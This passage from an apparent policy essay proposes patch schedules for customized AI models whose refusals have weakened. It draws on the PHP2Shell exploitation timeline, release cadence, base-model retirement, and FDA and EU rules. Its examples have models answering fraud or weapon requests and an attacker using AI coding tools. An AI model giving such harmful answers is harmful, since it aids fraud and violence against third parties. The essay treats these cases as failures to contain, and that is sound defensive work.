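The 22 October entry comes from *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026), and the 26 October entry comes from *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK). The 29 October figures are from *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026). *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reports the November flaw.

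The feared wave of mass break-ins had not come by the end of October, but some attacks succeeded. Dream dated most of the firewall attacks to 23 and 24 October, two or three days after the patches and before 26 October, when the public record still showed no attacks. Two of the compromised firewalls seemed to belong to an organization affiliated with the US government, and the attacker may still have had access to its network.

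An operator of those firewalls who waited ten days for others to find faults in the patch would have waited too long, though some may have had no choice because the manufacturer had not yet shipped the fix. Most operators who waited a week probably came to no harm. The attacker in Dream's report started from about 19,000 firewalls, narrowed them to 240 targets and broke into 24. The time operators can safely wait before patching seems to have become very short for exposed systems that someone particularly wants to attack, but this is less clear for the rest.

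It is uncertain how far AI was responsible. Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi, but we don't know how long the same work would have taken without them. Calif's success is better evidence of a change, because Calif turned bugs that others had set aside into a serious threat. A provider that gives a weakness the lowest priority should review it every few months.

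Rushing also caused problems. Some of Japan's banks went offline. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. Three days is a reasonable deadline only for an organization that already has an inventory of its software. In December, Irei was still asking whether the industry had overreacted (*PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026).

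For a customized model, attacks may start even sooner after someone publishes a working harmful request. The PHP flaws were hard to exploit, and attackers had to adapt their code to each kind of server, whereas anyone can paste a harmful request into another model. A provider that shares such requests with cloud hosts or customers before the patch is ready should therefore already have a filter running, in case the requests leak. Each harmful answer may do less damage, though, because most don't give the recipient control of a server.

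### Fixed dates or release when ready

Some software companies release security patches on a fixed schedule, as Google does each month for Android. Others release each fix when it is ready. A fixed schedule helps customers plan. For example, a clinic can reserve two days of a doctor's time to check the patched model's answers. It also means one round of testing instead of several. But a finished repair waits an average of 15 days for a monthly release.

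Bundling repairs also makes a release more likely to contain a serious fault. If a release contains five separate repairs, each with a 5% chance of a serious fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the repairs share one adapter, rolling back a faulty repair also removes the others.

Releasing each patch when it's ready avoids the wait, but for repairs to the weights, the staged release limits how often a provider can release patches. With a week's wait after each of the first two groups, a release takes at least two weeks. A provider that started a new release every week would have up to three under way at once and might not know which patch had caused a customer's complaint. Several of the faults described earlier took much longer than a week to find, which is another reason to avoid a very short interval.

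The two approaches work well together if a provider keeps a monthly date for ordinary repairs and makes exceptions for urgent ones. The PHP developers made a similar distinction when researchers disclosed another serious flaw days after the emergency release. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that this flaw did not get an emergency patch. The exceptions need written criteria, agreed in advance, because otherwise every repair will seem urgent to the team that built it.

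### How often base models change

The case for patching depends partly on how long customers would otherwise wait for a better model. Arif and colleagues assume that developers release major versions "typically once or twice a year" and that small patches should fill the gap between releases.

That pace looks too slow for OpenAI in 2026. It released GPT-5.5 in April, was recommending GPT-6 Luna as a replacement by October, and prepared a GPT-6.1 but decided not to release it. The premise could still be right if only a change in the first number counts as major. But customers have to retest their applications whenever the weights change, whatever the developer calls the new version.

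Releasing new base models faster doesn't repair existing customized models, so how long the old base stays in service matters more. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro in service for exactly one year, enough for 12 monthly patches or four quarterly ones. Customers of a model with six months left might reasonably rely on a filter and put their effort into moving to its replacement. Open-weight models may have no end date, so there may be no limit on the number of patches.

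### Rules on updates

Three sets of rules could affect the timing, but none was written mainly for weakened refusals.

**Medical software in the United States.** When a manufacturer significantly changes an authorized medical device, it normally has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new review. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers agree on some changes with the FDA in advance, in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalized its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission.

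These rules apply to a customized model only if it is part of a medical device, such as software that helps doctors diagnose a disease. They would usually not apply to a clinic's appointment assistant. A plan could probably cover a specific repair, such as a safety adapter that has to pass fixed tests of refusals and medical accuracy. It is less clear whether a plan could cover a move to a new base model, which might change almost every answer.

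A manufacturer can generally install a purely cybersecurity fix without a new submission, but a patch that changes a model's medical answers would be hard to describe that way. The host also shouldn't install such a patch without telling the manufacturer, who has to show that each change followed the plan. As early as 2002, Beattie and colleagues named FDA certification as one reason for slow patching.

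The EU's **Cyber Resilience Act** covers hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026 and most of its other duties from 11 December 2027. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years, and supply security updates separately from new features where technically feasible.

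A company that sells a program containing a customized model would probably have these duties for the whole program. A company that builds a model only for its own staff would not, because it doesn't put a product on the market. The law generally doesn't cover an online service unless a product needs it to work and the product's manufacturer is responsible for it. The law also exempts many medical devices, which have their own rules.

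It is unclear whether a weakened refusal counts as a vulnerability. It very likely does if a stranger can get the model to reveal a customer database. The argument for counting it is much weaker if the model only explains how to commit fraud, because the law deals with attacks on digital products and their users' systems.

The five-year support period could cause more trouble than the reporting deadlines. A hosted base model may be available for only a year or two, so a manufacturer that relies on one may have to move its product to a new one several times in that period.

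**The EU's AI Act** requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification.

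Ordinary customization falls far short of that. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, so a customer fully fine-tuning it would need to train on about 5 trillion to reach a third. A customer who goes through 15,000 examples of 500 tokens each three times trains on 22.5 million tokens, about 220,000 times fewer. A safety patch is usually small too. If the customer doesn't know how much computing the original model took, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold, which is also far beyond a job of this size.

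The act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk, can take on the provider's duties even if it used very little computing. A change that the original provider planned for and assessed beforehand does not count as substantial. It would therefore help the provider to describe safety patches in the first assessment, much as an American device manufacturer would. Whether an unplanned patch counts may depend on how much it changes the system's behaviour. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, so companies should check which date applies to them.

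CISA's three-day deadline applies to federal civilian agencies and covers catalogued flaws in software and equipment, so it doesn't determine how often to patch a model either. An agency that ran a customized model would have to patch such flaws in the server under it, but the deadline wouldn't require the agency to fix problems with the model's refusals.

### A schedule in tiers

Nobody has tested a patch schedule on customized models. The one below is an inference from the software evidence and from the times that researchers measured for model repairs:

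| Tier | Timing | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Within hours, and at most three days | Add or retrain a filter, disconnect tools or restrict access |
| Repair | Monthly for hosted models, quarterly for self-hosted ones | Release a tested patch to the weights that includes all earlier repairs |
| Rebase | Start at least six months before retirement | Try the new base, recreate the customization if necessary, then repair and test it |

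The three-day limit matches CISA's and is realistic for a filter, since Sangfor retrains its classifier in 16 to 24 hours. Self-hosted customers get quarterly releases because some might skip monthly ones. The notice period is six months because developers are usually slow to move off a retired model. Hosts don't always give that much notice, so customers should test each likely replacement when it appears.

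CISA's four questions also work for deciding what needs containing at once, with small changes:

- Can strangers use the model?
- Is anyone already getting the harmful answers?
- Can someone automate the request?
- Can the model act, or only write?

A public model that strangers are already using to issue false refunds belongs in the first tier. The patch for an internal SQL model that gives less than one harmful answer a month can wait for the next ordinary release. A model that gives workable instructions for a weapon needs immediate action even if the answers to all four questions are reassuring.

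Suppose someone reports that a hosted customer's help desk model is answering requests for help with fraud. The host confirms the report and has a filter running after one day. The next monthly release is 15 days away. The filter would reduce the number of harmful answers before then from about 15 to about two, but it would also block around 640 harmless requests. A filter trained only on fraud should block fewer of them.

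If the patch passes its tests before the monthly date, the host can install it on the help desk straight away, as part of the first group, because the host can roll back quickly and an exposed model gains most from an early repair. The other models then get the patch on the monthly date. The filter should stay on for at least a few weeks afterwards. The customer supplies test cases and checks the answers but doesn't have to install anything.

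Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models hosted by Microsoft are due to shut down in October 2027. If the help desk used one, the customer would need to start testing a replacement by mid-April 2027.

**A self-hosted customer.** Suppose an insurer runs its own fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 8B for its staff and several hundred independent brokers. When the provider publishes a warning, someone at the insurer has to read it and find out whether the model is affected. If it is, the insurer can put a ready-made classifier in front of the model. If it has no spare computer to run one, it can limit access to its own staff for a few days.

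When the quarterly patch arrives, the insurer keeps its old checkpoint and runs its own claims through both versions. It has no reason to delay these tests, because nobody else will find the faults that affect only its claims. It might still wait a week or two for other customers' reports before installing the patch, particularly if rolling back would be slow. This delay adds little risk if the filter works well. If there is no filter and the brokers still have access, the insurer should install the patch as soon as its own tests pass.

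No host will retire the insurer's model, so the insurer has to decide for itself when to move to a new base model. The provider could help by announcing how long it will publish patches for each version. If the provider doesn't, the insurer might review the decision once a year and move when it can no longer get repairs or make them itself.
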